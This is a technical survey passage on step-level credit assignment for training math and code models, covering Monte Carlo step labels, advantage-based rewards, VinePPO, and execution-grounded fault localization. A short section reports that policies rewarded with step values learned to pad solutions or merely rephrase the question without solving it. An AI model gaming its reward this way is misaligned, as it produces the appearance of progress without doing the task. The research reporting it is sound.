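Step 5 finishes the program, so a single test run settles its value at 0.

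A developer who wants to know which steps were bad will get a different answer from each column. The hard labels point to step 3 and everything after it, including the correct bookkeeping in step 4. They count step 2 as good, because the completer could still rescue the plan. The soft labels also put steps 3 and 4 level at the bottom, but they give step 2 a middling score. The advantages put no blame on step 4, since by then there was nothing left to lose, and divide the blame between steps 2 and 3. All three columns come from the same 40 rollouts. (With so few per prefix, the small credit for step 1 rests on one extra pass and could easily be chance.)

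Dai and colleagues label lines of code this way, but most of the research has used mathematics problems, where a computer compares the final answer with a known one instead of running tests.

### Step labels without annotators

*MATH-SHEPHERD* (2023) used the procedure to build a large training set for mathematics. It defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each wrote 15 solutions per training problem from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A 7-billion-parameter completer then finished every prefix eight times. This produced about 440,000 solutions with a label on each step. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their process reward model on the hard labels, because a language model can learn these by predicting one of two words.

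The process reward model was first used to choose among finished solutions. For each problem, a language model wrote 256 solutions, and the reward model scored each one by its weakest step. The next table gives the percentage of correct choices on 500 MATH problems. In the last column, the scores of solutions with the same final answer are combined.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Process reward model with pooling |
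|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 45.2 |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

On GSM8K, the process reward model beat the outcome reward model by only 0.7 to 1.4 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that outcome scores work well there because the solutions are short.

A question from a Hungarian school exam shows how the process and outcome reward models differ. One solution added up six terms of a sequence and got 90 + 15d instead of 108 + 15d. The process reward model gave 0.99 to the harmless first step, 0.53 to the wrong sum and 0.38 to later steps that depended on it. The outcome reward model gave this solution 0.84, higher than the 0.73 it gave to one with the correct answer.

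Wang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, using the process reward model's score as the reward at the end of each step. Mistral-7B rose from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH and from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K. With an outcome reward model, it reached 31.3% and 81.8%. Across two policies and two datasets, step scores improved accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points over the outcome reward model. The comparison favors step scores somewhat, because the alternative was a learned outcome model, not the exact answer check that DeepSeek later used for R1.

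The reward model also became less useful as the policy improved. Before the PPO training, it chose a correct MATH solution from Mistral's 256 candidates 37.3% of the time, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, the reward model scored 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%. Wang and colleagues think the original reward model was too weak to supervise the improved policy, which fits DeepSeek's complaint that such models need retraining.

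The researchers checked the labels by judging 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer and four rollouts per step, the hard labels agreed with the human judgments 86% of the time. Two older automatic methods, which compare steps with reference solutions, agreed about 75% of the time. A sample of 160 leaves a margin of error of around five points, and the check did not cover the harder MATH problems.

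More rollouts made the hard labels less accurate. A single lucky success changes a label from 0 to 1, and more rollouts make one more likely. If a completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the step has a 34% chance of being labeled 1 with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Soft labels do not have this problem and moved closer to the human judgments as rollouts increased. Surprisingly, reward models trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

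Larger completers also gave better labels, and a completer trained without the 160 questions did much worse than one trained with them.

### Finding the first error by halving

Labeling every step takes N rollouts per step, which requires a lot of compute for long solutions. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the number of rollouts with OmegaPRM, an algorithm that uses binary search to find only the first error. It cuts a failed solution in the middle and samples completions from the first half. If any of them succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If none succeeds, it searches the first half. It repeats this until a single step remains.

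In the window example, four rollouts pass when the solution is cut after step 2 and none pass when it is cut after step 3, so step 3 is the first error. Testing only these two prefixes takes 16 rollouts, compared with 32 for testing all four intermediate prefixes.

Binary search saves more completions on longer solutions. Suppose a failed solution has 32 steps and the developer samples eight completions per cut. Checking every step takes 32 × 8 = 256 completions. Binary search needs five cuts to narrow 32 steps to one, plus a batch of eight from the problem alone to confirm that the completer can solve it. The total is at most 6 × 8 = 48 completions, and fewer if sampling stops at the first success.

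The search relies on a logical property of prefixes. If some continuation of steps 1 to 4 passes, then steps 1 to 3 also have a passing continuation, namely step 4 followed by the rest. As a prefix grows, it can therefore lose the possibility of success but never regain it. (A model that can retract an earlier claim could in principle rescue almost any prefix. In practice, a label of 1 means that the completer succeeded within the allotted tries.)

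A sampled estimate can fall to zero and rise again. Suppose a plan is sound but difficult, so the completer succeeds from it only 1% of the time. Eight rollouts will then all fail about 92% of the time, and the algorithm will look for an error before the cut. If the next step in the solution supplies the missing idea, the success rate after it might be 50%. Luo and colleagues assume no such misleading results when they describe the search, but in practice they tried to limit them by removing problems that were too hard or too easy for the model.

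OmegaPRM also saves its rollouts in a tree, so that one failed rollout can become the starting point of the next search. It prefers rollouts that failed from a promising position, and gives rollout r from prefix s the priority

$$Q(s,r) = \alpha^{\,1-\mathrm{MC}(s)}\,\beta^{\,\mathrm{len}(r)/L},$$

where MC(s) is the share of rollouts from s that succeed, len(r) is the rollout's length in tokens, and α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500 are settings. A failed rollout of 500 tokens has a priority of 0.83 if seven in eight succeed from the same prefix, and 0.49 if only one in eight does. A second term favors prefixes that the algorithm has rarely visited. Luo and colleagues expect a reward model to learn most from mistakes that the policy should have avoided.

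With the same amount of computation, labeling every step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many. Binary search can explain only a factor of about four, because the researchers aimed to divide each solution into 16 pieces, and searching 16 pieces by halving takes about four checks instead of 16. Most of the gain presumably came from reusing rollouts.

A reward model trained on 1.5 million of OmegaPRM's automatic step labels weighted the votes of 64 solutions per problem. Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% for single solutions to 69.4%, but an unweighted majority vote already reached 67.2%. Weighting with a reward model trained on PRM800K, a set of human step labels, reached 67.6%. For Gemma 2 27B, the figures were 54.7% for the unweighted vote, 57.2% with the human labels and 58.2% with OmegaPRM's. The automatic labels were therefore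 at least as useful as the human ones for weighting votes, though neither improved much on the unweighted vote.

Luo and colleagues found a clearer difference between hard and soft labels than Wang and colleagues did. On a small test set, a reward model trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels.

### Why the change in value makes a better reward

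A developer training a policy on these estimates can reward each step with either the value after it or the change in value. The choice matters because training pushes the policy to maximize its total reward over the whole solution.

In the window example, the advantages add up to 0.125 - 0.25 - 0.5 = -0.625, which is again the final reward minus the starting value (0 - 5/8). Every passing solution totals 1 - 5/8 = +0.375, whatever its steps, so ranking solutions by total advantage is the same as ranking them by whether they pass.

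Values do not cancel in this way when summed. The failed window solution scores 0.75 after step 1, 0.5 after step 2 and nothing after that, for a total of 1.25. Suppose another solution starts from the idea of comparing running totals, a method from which the completer passes only one time in eight, and then implements it correctly. Its total is 0.125 + 1 = 1.125. Training a policy to maximize the sum of values will therefore favor the program that fails.

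Jia and colleagues prove both points in general. Their Theorem 6 concerns a developer who estimates the advantages of any policy μ and trains a new policy π̂ on those estimates. It guarantees that

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2H\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\nu)}\;\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{alg}}.$$

The left side is the gap in true expected reward between the best possible policy and the trained one. On the right, ε_stat is the root-mean-square error of the advantage estimates on the data distribution ν. As in Theorem 1, H is the number of steps and C_sa is the coverage measure, but coverage is now taken over all possible policies. The last term, ε_alg, is the amount by which training falls short of the best policy for the estimated rewards. If the estimates and the training are both perfect, the trained policy is optimal even when μ is a poor policy. The theorem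 does not show that training on advantages is faster than training on final results.

Theorem 7 shows that the same guarantee fails for values. The proof uses a game in which a player goes left or right and then picks one of two moves. These earn 1 or 0 on the left and 2/3 or 1/2 on the right. The policy μ that supplies the values always picks the worse second move, so under μ going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 1/2.

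| Path | True reward | Sum of values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then the better move | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right, then the better move | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A player who maximizes the sum of values goes right and loses a third of a point, while a player who maximizes the sum of advantages goes left.

Theorem 7 applies to training that rewards every step with a value, as Wang and colleagues' PPO runs did. It shows that such training can go wrong, but it doesn't always, and those runs improved the policies. The theorem doesn't apply to using step scores to choose among finished solutions.

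If hard labels are used as rewards, each step that leaves success possible earns a point, so a policy can earn more by adding harmless steps. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) observed something similar in *Rewarding Progress* when they used values from a strong completer as rewards. The trained policies only rephrased the question and never solved it.

Setlur and colleagues also explain why values can be a poor guide for search. Beam search keeps a few promising prefixes, samples several next steps from each, and retains the best results. Ranking those results by value mixes the quality of the new step with the quality of everything before it, so a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong prefix can displace a step that raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one.

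One proposal is to reward *progress*, the change in the chance of success that a step causes, instead of mathematical correctness, which is what step rewards are usually meant to measure. A model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to find an answer, and on this view such steps deserve credit if they help.

### Choosing the model that measures progress

Progress depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call this model the *prover* and add its advantage to the ordinary reward, so that the effective reward for step a after prefix s is

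$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where Q^π is the policy's own chance of success after the step, A^μ is the change in the prover's chance of success, and α sets the weight of the bonus.

The policy is not useful as its own prover. Training on final results already credits each step, on average, with its advantage under the policy, so adding that advantage again does not change the average direction of the update. A very weak prover fails from nearly every prefix and a very strong one succeeds from nearly every prefix, so with either one, the change in success rate at each step is close to zero.

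Setlur and colleagues built suitable provers by letting the policy try K times and keeping the best result. If the policy succeeds with probability p and the selection is perfect, this prover succeeds with probability 1 - (1 - p)^K. In the first table of invented values for the window solution, the false claim in step 3 lowered the policy's chance of success from 0.10 to 0.02. Different provers would measure the step as follows.

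| Tries (K) | Chance before step 3 | Chance after step 3 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.020 | -0.080 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.078 | -0.266 |
| 32 | 0.966 | 0.476 | -0.490 |
| 128 | 1.000 | 0.925 | -0.075 |

A moderate number of tries enlarges the difference, but too many remove it. The best number of tries (K) depends on the policy's success rate. For beam search with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, four tries worked better than two or 32.

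The steps that help a good prover must also broadly be the ones that help the policy. A prover that relies on a method the policy cannot carry out will reward steps that do not help the policy succeed. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the policy's improvement. The bound rises as the prover's advantages vary more across the policy's possible steps, and falls when the two models' advantages conflict. A prover weaker than the policy can still meet both conditions.

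Beam search guided by a model trained to predict the prover's advantages on MATH problems was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, the progress bonus raised accuracy by more than 7% over training on outcomes alone, and the 2-billion-parameter policy reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover even for the 9-billion-parameter policy.

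Setlur and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to exploration. Outcome rewards discourage every step of a failed solution, but the bonus can encourage a helpful step even when the solution goes wrong later. The trained policies also solved some problems that the original policy had not solved in 256 attempts.

### Rollouts in place of a critic

A developer can also skip the learned scorer and sample rollouts during training. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) keeps PPO but replaces its critic with Monte Carlo estimates. For every step of a training solution, the current policy writes K new completions, with K = 9 as the standard setting. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, which is the change in the share of completions that succeed from before the step to after it. The policy does not train on these extra completions.

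Here the policy acts as its own prover. Setlur and colleagues argue that this cannot change the average direction of training, so the benefit must come from less noise. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that the update is correct on average for any number of completions K, even K = 1, and that a larger K makes it less noisy. Zhang adds that the completions must come from the same sampling process as the original, and that feeding the text back into a model may not exactly restore its earlier internal state.

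Kazemnejad and colleagues accurately estimated the value of each prefix from 256 rollouts, then used these values to test whether PPO's critic could pick the best of five possible next steps. For most of training, it did barely better than chance. Yet by the usual statistical measure, the critic explained 70% to 90% of the variation in results. It could probably do this by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it compare two steps on the same problem. The critic's errors also grew toward the end of a solution, while the errors of the rollout estimates shrank.

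Most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success. This suits the Monte Carlo method, because a few rollouts are enough to recognize a prefix that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

On MATH and GSM8K, VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and several simpler methods with both of the models tested. Each training iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer training steps with the smaller model and 2.8 times fewer with the larger one, so it needed only about a third and two-thirds of the time, respectively. Increasing the number of rollouts per prefix from one to three and then nine raised the final accuracy and reduced the total time.

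Later methods place the rollouts more selectively. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, argue that splitting short solutions at fixed token counts wastes samples, because the value can hardly change where the policy gives its next tokens a probability near one. They instead split the solution so that each segment contains five tokens to which the policy gave a low probability, and apply the segment's advantage only to those tokens. On GSM8K, their 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 56.7%, compared with 45.7% for GRPO, and the method generated training data faster than VinePPO.

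Much of that gain did not require step values. When Guo and colleagues restricted ordinary GRPO updates to the low-probability tokens, the score rose from 45.7% to 53.6%. Segment credit added only about three more points.

Guo and colleagues consider VinePPO impractical for long reasoning, so they sample solutions as a tree. The policy writes six openings, six continuations of each opening, and six endings for each continuation, for a total of 216 complete solutions. A branch's value is the average result of the solutions below it, and its advantage is the difference between its value and those of its sibling branches. The policy can train on every branch, so the same samples are used for both estimating values and training. Guo and colleagues thus deliberately create the shared openings that Sullivan and Koller found in GRPO groups.

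The researchers tested the tree method on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 500 MATH problems. When solutions were limited to about 2,000 tokens, the model scored 73.6% after training with the tree method and 62.0% after training with GRPO. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the scores were 84.8% and 84.0%. The finer credit seems to have taught the model mainly to reach answers in fewer tokens.

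Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to agents. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) uses the change in value across segments of an agent's tool use. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model compare several attempts and pick one segment that may have decided the result. The method then samples rollouts only at the two ends of that segment.

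All of these estimates depend on some rollouts succeeding. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested VinePPO and progress rewards on a task that a 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved at the start. The model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. Every rollout failed, so every value and advantage was 0. The model learned nothing with either method, although each iteration took about five times as long as with a version of GRPO.

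Prakash and Buvanesh then gave the progress method two stronger provers, which solved the task about 65% and 85% of the time. At first, the provers produced nonzero advantages for 50% to 60% of steps, but the policy still failed and often ended up repeating characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers differed too much from the policy. On a smaller graph, which the model solved about 20% of the time at the start, all the methods succeeded, and VinePPO needed fewer iterations than the version of GRPO.

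The model finally learned to solve the large graph from final results alone when Prakash and Buvanesh mixed easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, into the training data. Easier graphs with only two branches, or with branches of only two nodes, did not help.

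## The case for locating the fault with the program itself

With rollouts, a developer judges a step by the programs that follow it, and so needs many finished programs to judge one step. A failed program contains direct evidence of its own fault. A developer can record which lines run, watch the variables change, alter one line and rerun the rest, or run a single function alone. A mathematical solution in ordinary language can't be run, so someone has to read it to find where it goes wrong. Supporters of this approach argue that a few extra runs can locate the fault in a program, even when the problem is so hard that every rollout would fail.

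### Error messages

The simplest evidence is the line number in an error message. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, used it to train a model with 770 million parameters on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems. They sorted Python's errors into three groups:

- Most errors, such as an undefined name or a division by zero, bring a penalty of 0.3 on the tokens of the reported line.
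- Time-outs and runaway recursion bring the same penalty on every token, because they usually reflect the logic of the whole program.
- Wrong indentation and unclosed triple quotes bring no penalty, because they can have many causes.

A penalty on one short line would have little weight next to a penalty on the whole program. The method therefore multiplies the line's penalty by the ratio of program length to line length, which is 20 for a 10-token line in a 200-token program. Two other rewards still apply to the whole program, one for the type of result and one for the share of tests passed.

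On 5,000 test problems, adding the line penalties to the reward for the type of result raised pass@1 from 1.37% to 1.41%, a difference of two problems. The share of problems solved at least once in 1,000 attempts rose from 18.3% to 19.3%. When the researchers trained a larger model with the full method, its programs crashed less often, but some that no longer crashed gave wrong answers instead. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method helps more with crashes than with semantic errors. The window program never crashes, so it would receive only penalties that cover the whole program.

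The reported line can also be the wrong one. If a program uses a library without importing it, Python reports the first line that uses the library. The fault is the missing import, so the method would penalize a correct line.

### Coverage

A developer can also record which lines each test runs, known as the test's coverage. Code that never ran cannot have produced the wrong output, so *StepCoder* (2024), a training method that also breaks long problems into shorter completion tasks, leaves the tokens of unexecuted code out of the update. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, this exclusion makes no difference when a program runs all its code and still gives a wrong answer. The window program, for example, runs every line on [5, -4, 1].

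Software engineers compare coverage across many tests, which they call spectrum-based fault localization. A line is more suspicious if failing tests run it and passing tests do not. A common score is the Ochiai formula:

$$\mathrm{Ochiai}(\ell) = \frac{f_\ell}{\sqrt{F\,(f_\ell + p_\ell)}}$$

Here f_ℓ is the number of failing tests that run line ℓ, p_ℓ is the number of passing tests that run it, and F is the total number of failing tests. The score is 1 for a line that every failing test runs and no passing test does.

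Suppose a developer runs the window program on four tests:

| List | k | Result | Does the program drop numbers from the left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5, -4, 1] | 2 | Fails | Yes |
| [1, 1, 3] | 2 | Passes | Yes |
| [2, 2, 1] | 3 | Passes | Yes |
| [1, 1] | 5 | Passes | No |

All four tests run most of the lines, so those lines score 1/√4 = 0.50. Only the failing test and two passing tests run the lines that drop a number, so those lines score 1/√3 = 0.58. The formula therefore gives its highest score to the lines that contain the faulty rule.

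This success depends on the last test. If the developer replaces it with a list that makes the program drop a number and still pass, every line scores 0.50. If the developer instead adds 20 short lists whose sums never exceed k, the dropping lines stay at 0.58 and the others fall to 0.20. The new tests contain no information about negative numbers, so the dropping lines stand out only because the program seldom runs them.

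More fundamentally, coverage shows whether a line ran, but not whether the assumption behind it was true at the time. The assumption that extending the window can only raise the sum becomes false when the program reads the -4, but the line that reads it also reads every other number. If the task had allowed only positive numbers, the same program would have been correct. A developer who sees the score of 0.58 knows which lines to look at but still has to work out that they rely on a false assumption.

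### Altering one line at a time

A more active method is to change part of a correct program and see whether it still works. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, used such changes to produce step labels. The procedure, which they call PRLCoder, starts from a correct reference solution:

1. Divide the solution into lines or into blocks of statements.
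2. Label every opening of the solution as good, since it leads to a correct program.
3. Have a teacher model rewrite one line or block. A *refactoring* tries to preserve what the code does, and a *mutation* changes it.
4. Put the rewritten part back, leave the rest of the program as it was, and run the tests.
5. Label the opening up to and including the rewritten part as good if the program passes, and as bad if it fails.

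Each label needs only one altered program and its tests, whereas a Monte Carlo label needs several completions. In an early version of the work, Ye and colleagues obtained 3,469 good and 2,674 bad training examples from 374 MBPP problems. They found that some lines with errors passed MBPP's few tests, so they had a language model write more.

The published version uses APPS+, a cleaned-up version of APPS with 7,413 problems, about half of them for training. The researchers trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model separately with PPO, using a process reward model trained on the labels, and with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO needs no reward model and directly makes the good version of a passage more likely relative to the bad version. The table gives pass@1 on the test problems, in percent.

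| Training method | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the reference solutions | 49.1 | 19.9 | 6.8 | 30.0 |
| *StepCoder* | 59.7 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 36.1 |
| Line labels, reward model and PPO | 57.4 | 23.4 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Line labels and DPO | 60.2 | 24.2 | 8.4 | 36.7 |
| Block labels and DPO | 61.9 | 26.4 | 11.8 | 38.8 |

The reward model was right only about 75% of the time, and PPO with this model did slightly worse than *StepCoder*. Ye and colleagues suggest that unimportant lines and long prefixes made the reward model's task harder. Labels for whole blocks worked better than labels for lines, at least with DPO. The lead over *StepCoder* on competition problems is only about five problems, though it looks large.

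These results do not show how much of the gain comes from step labels. The best version uses a different training algorithm from the outcome-based methods as well as different labels, and no DPO run used only whole-program labels. DPO also trains directly on text from correct solutions and from the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Some of the gain could come from that text, although training the starting model only to imitate the reference solutions raised its score of 29.1% by less than a point.

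A common objection to the method is that errors introduced by altering a correct program differ from the mistakes a model makes. Someone who changes one line of a correct solution to the block problem may produce an off-by-one error or a reversed comparison, but is unlikely to produce the window program, whose whole plan is wrong. Ye and colleagues reply that the errors in their dataset overlap substantially with those of the model they trained. Their evidence is a set of matching examples, which shows that some errors coincide but not how many of the model's errors the dataset misses.

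The labels also depend on the unchanged part of the program. Suppose the reference solution checks every block, using j for the position of the last number. A teacher rewrites the loop so that j is the position just after the last number. Both conventions are sound, but the remaining lines still use the old one, so the program fails and the new line gets a bad label. Monte Carlo rollouts would probably give the same line a good label, because the completer could write the remaining lines to match. A mutation label therefore measures whether a line fits one particular program, rather than whether the program can still be completed correctly after that line, as a Monte Carlo label does.

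### Comparing a failed run with a correct one

Kumar and colleagues propose Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment (EGCA), which applies to programs the policy wrote itself. It runs a failed program and a correct reference solution on the same input and looks for the first point where their variables differ. It then assigns all of the credit or blame to the tokens that produced this difference.

Before the policy writes anything, a second language model, the debugger, reads the problem and the reference solution and lists structural rules, such as which data structure to use or how fast the program should be. The method adds these rules to the policy's prompt, which makes its programs more similar to the reference. The policy then writes 16 programs per problem, and the method sorts them into four groups.

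| Group | What happened | Share of samples | Tokens that receive the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The program did not compile, or it crashed | 8% | Those at the reported location |
| Constraint | It broke a rule, or its structure was too different from the reference | 12% | All |
| Correct | It passed every test | 45% | All |
| Logic | It ran and resembled the reference but failed a test | 35% | Those where it first departs from the reference |

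For a logic failure, the method takes the first failing test and divides the run into blocks, about 12 per program on average. After each block k it records the values of the variables, S_k, and compares them with the reference's values at the same point. The first difference is at block

$$k^* = \min\{k : S_k \ne S_k^{\mathrm{ref}}\},$$

and the advantage of each token t in program i is

$$a_{i,t} = \begin{cases} A_i / |T_{k^*}| & \text{if } t \in T_{k^*} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

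A_i is the program's ordinary GRPO advantage, and T_k* is the set of tokens in the block. If a program has 100 tokens and an advantage of -0.4, spreading the advantage evenly would give each token -0.004. If the fault is in a block of eight tokens, EGCA gives each of those eight -0.05 and the other tokens zero.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a program that should find the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list. The program uses ≥ where it needs >, so it returns 4 for [1, 3, 3, 5] instead of 3. The first three comparisons are:

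| Numbers compared | Correct program (>) | Faulty program (≥) |
|---|---|---|
| Second and first: 3 and 1 | Extends the subsequence | Extends it |
| Third and first: 3 and 1 | Extends it | Extends it |
| Third and second: 3 and 3 | Leaves it alone | Extends it |

The runs diverge at the third comparison, so the blame falls on the code that contains the ≥ sign.

However, the published formulas have a serious gap. When the reward is the share of tests passed, a nearly correct program can score above its group's average and get a positive advantage, as the window solutions did earlier. EGCA would then put all of this advantage on the block with the ≥ sign, while ordinary GRPO would spread it over the whole program. This matters most on problems where few samples are fully correct, because the average is then low enough for a nearly correct program to exceed it.

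### How strong the evidence for EGCA is

Kumar and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on APPS+ and tested it on MBPP and on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. EGCA scored 82.1% on HumanEval and 68.9% on MBPP, compared with 79.0% and 67.4% for GRPO. Training with EGCA took 18% longer.

The 3.1-point gain on HumanEval is about five problems out of 164. With that many problems and a score near 80%, the standard error of a single score is also about three points, although a comparison on the same problems is more precise. The 1.5-point gain on MBPP is seven or eight problems out of 500. CodeRL+, which adds a training task about how programs execute, scored 81.6% on HumanEval and 67.4% on MBPP, so EGCA's lead over it on HumanEval is less than one problem.

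Some of the other comparisons are probably not like for like. Kumar and colleagues state that every method had the same training budget. But their scores for supervised training, RLTF and *StepCoder* match those in Ye and colleagues' paper to the decimal on both benchmarks, which suggests they took these numbers from earlier work.

The best evidence that the location matters comes from changing which block receives the credit:

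| Block that receives the credit | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| First difference | 82.1 | 68.9 |
| Last difference | 80.2 | 67.5 |
| Random block that ran | 79.6 | 67.1 |
| Whole program | 79.0 | 67.4 |

The random block did about as well as the whole program and worse than the first difference, so concentrating the update on a few tokens is not enough to produce the gain. The last row matches the GRPO baseline exactly and may be the same run, in which case it also lacks the structural rules in the prompt. The random-block run presumably had them, so the rules alone are unlikely to explain the gain.

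Whether the program locates the fault at all is a harder question. Matching the structure of two programs does not reliably locate the fault behind a difference in their runs, so the debugger reads both traces and chooses the block. Kumar and colleagues do not measure how often it chooses correctly, but they compare debuggers of different strengths to test whether the policy simply learns programming from the debugger.

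| Debugger | Debugger's own scores (HumanEval / MBPP) | Policy's scores after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | | 79.0 / 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7 / 69.2 | 78.9 / 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 84.8 / 79.2 | 82.1 / 68.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | | 83.7 / 67.8 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the policy did not merely copy the debugger's skill, because it beat the smallest debugger by 8.2 points on HumanEval. But the policy already scored 78.6% before training. With the smallest debugger it gained 0.3 points, and it did no better than GRPO on HumanEval and worse on MBPP. The standard 7-billion-parameter debugger was better at programming than the policy, so the comparison with the smallest debugger does not rule out that the policy learned from the standard one.

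Two other controls are more convincing. Training the policy to imitate the teacher model's code reduced its scores to 60.9% and 58.1%. Using the teacher's judgments as rewards gave 76.3% and 66.1%. The debugger therefore seems to help by locating faults, but the method works only if the debugger locates them well enough.

The method also needs a correct solution to every training problem. Programming contests usually provide one, but a developer who asks a model for new software has none. Because the method can only compare similar programs, it treats a different algorithm as a violation. If the reference for the block problem compares running totals, the window program will probably be too different from it, and the method will again assign the blame to every token. A correct program that checks every block may break a speed rule and get a reward of 0 despite passing every test. Kumar and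 colleagues believe such cases are rare and suggest exempting programs that pass all tests.

### Questions about a running program

Developers can train a model to predict what programs do, as an alternative to locating faults in the programs it writes. In *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) generated short Python programs, averaging about ten lines, and recorded every step as the programs ran. They turned these records into questions about which statement runs next and what value and type a variable has afterwards, each with a single correct answer. For the window program on [5, -4, 1], one question could be what the sum is after the program drops the 5, and the answer is 0.

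The model also predicts the program's final output, and its reward combines the two:

$$R = 2\big[(1-\alpha)\,R_{\mathrm{out}} + \alpha\,R_{\mathrm{steps}}\big].$$

R_out is 1 if the predicted output is right and 0 otherwise, R_steps is the share of up to ten questions that the model answers correctly, and α is 0.5. A model that answers seven of ten questions correctly scores 1.7 if its predicted output is right and 0.7 if it is wrong.

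Tang and colleagues then trained the model to write programs in a second stage, using the share of tests passed as the reward. The table's first column gives a 7-billion-parameter model's average scores for predicting what programs do, measured before the second stage. The other column gives its average scores for writing programs, measured after that stage.

| Training before the second stage | Predicting execution | Writing programs |
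|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 53.9 |
| Predicting inputs and outputs | 71.4 | 54.6 |
| Worked examples, then predicting inputs and outputs | 76.3 | 54.9 |
| Worked examples, then step questions as well | 80.8 | 57.1 |

The step questions added 2.2 points to the average score for writing programs, more than the two other additions combined. When the researchers rewarded only answers about the next statement, the model became worse at tracking variables. It became much worse at following the program's path when they rewarded only answers about variables.

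This is full step-level supervision, since the interpreter checks each answer and there is no reward model to fool. But the steps come from a program the model didn't write. The training may help a model find that its own window program returns 2 for [5, -4, 1], if it tries an input with a negative number. The training does not penalize the claim that led the model to write that program.

### Tying code to the steps of a plan

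*RPM-MCTS* (Lin, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) connects execution to reasoning more directly. It searches for a plan in ordinary language, one step at a time. A language model completes the plan, writes code that strictly follows it, and runs the code on the public tests. If a test fails, the model goes through the code block by block with the test's input and identifies the first faulty step of the plan. The search keeps the steps before it and continues from there.

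For the window solution, the method could trace the wrong result to the block that drops numbers, match this block to step 3, and keep steps 1 and 2. That would preserve the decision to use a plain window, which cannot work. The search would have to abandon that branch later, which it can do because it also keeps alternatives to each step.

With Qwen3-235B as the language model, the method solved an average of 72.3% of problems across six test sets, compared with 64.6% for the model alone. Much of this gain came from features other than fault location, including the search itself and a library of correct solution steps that guides it. Lin and colleagues found that removing the test results lowered performance more than removing any other component, while removing the block-by-block debugging hardly changed it. They conclude that a capable model can usually locate the error from the test results.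 For such a model, a detailed trace may add little to an ordinary failure report.

### When each part can run alone

Execution assigns credit most clearly when a computer can score each part of a model's output separately. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write unit tests, which can be scored this way. Each task included a correct function and a set of *mutants*, which are copies of the function with a small deliberate error in each. A test catches a mutant if the correct function passes it and the mutant fails it.

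Let Δ_k be the share of mutants that test k is the first in its suite to catch. (A test that fails on the correct function gets a penalty instead.) Every token in test k receives its usual GRPO advantage plus

$$o_k = W(\Delta_k - \bar{\Delta}),$$

where Δ̄ is the average over the suite and W is 0.5. Suppose there are 100 mutants and three tests, which are the first to catch 40, 2 and 0 of them. The average is 0.14, so the tokens of the first test gain 0.13, while those of the other two lose 0.06 and 0.07.

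With this credit, a 4-billion-parameter model caught 49.9% of mutants using an average of 2.6 tests. Without it, the model caught 41.2% using 3.1 tests. The method achieved this even though it could match tests to tokens in only 67.8% of training samples and used ordinary GRPO for the rest. But the credit also lowered the share of tests that passed on the correct function from 77.1% to 68.8%. On a benchmark of wrong programs that people had submitted to programming contests, the full method caught 44.6%, compared with 32.4% for the best earlier method that the researchers tested.

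Even here, credit depends on the order of the tests. If two tests catch the same 40 mutants, the first gets all the credit and the second gets none, and swapping them would reverse the result. This makes sense when the goal is a short suite, but it also means a low score does not show that a test is bad.

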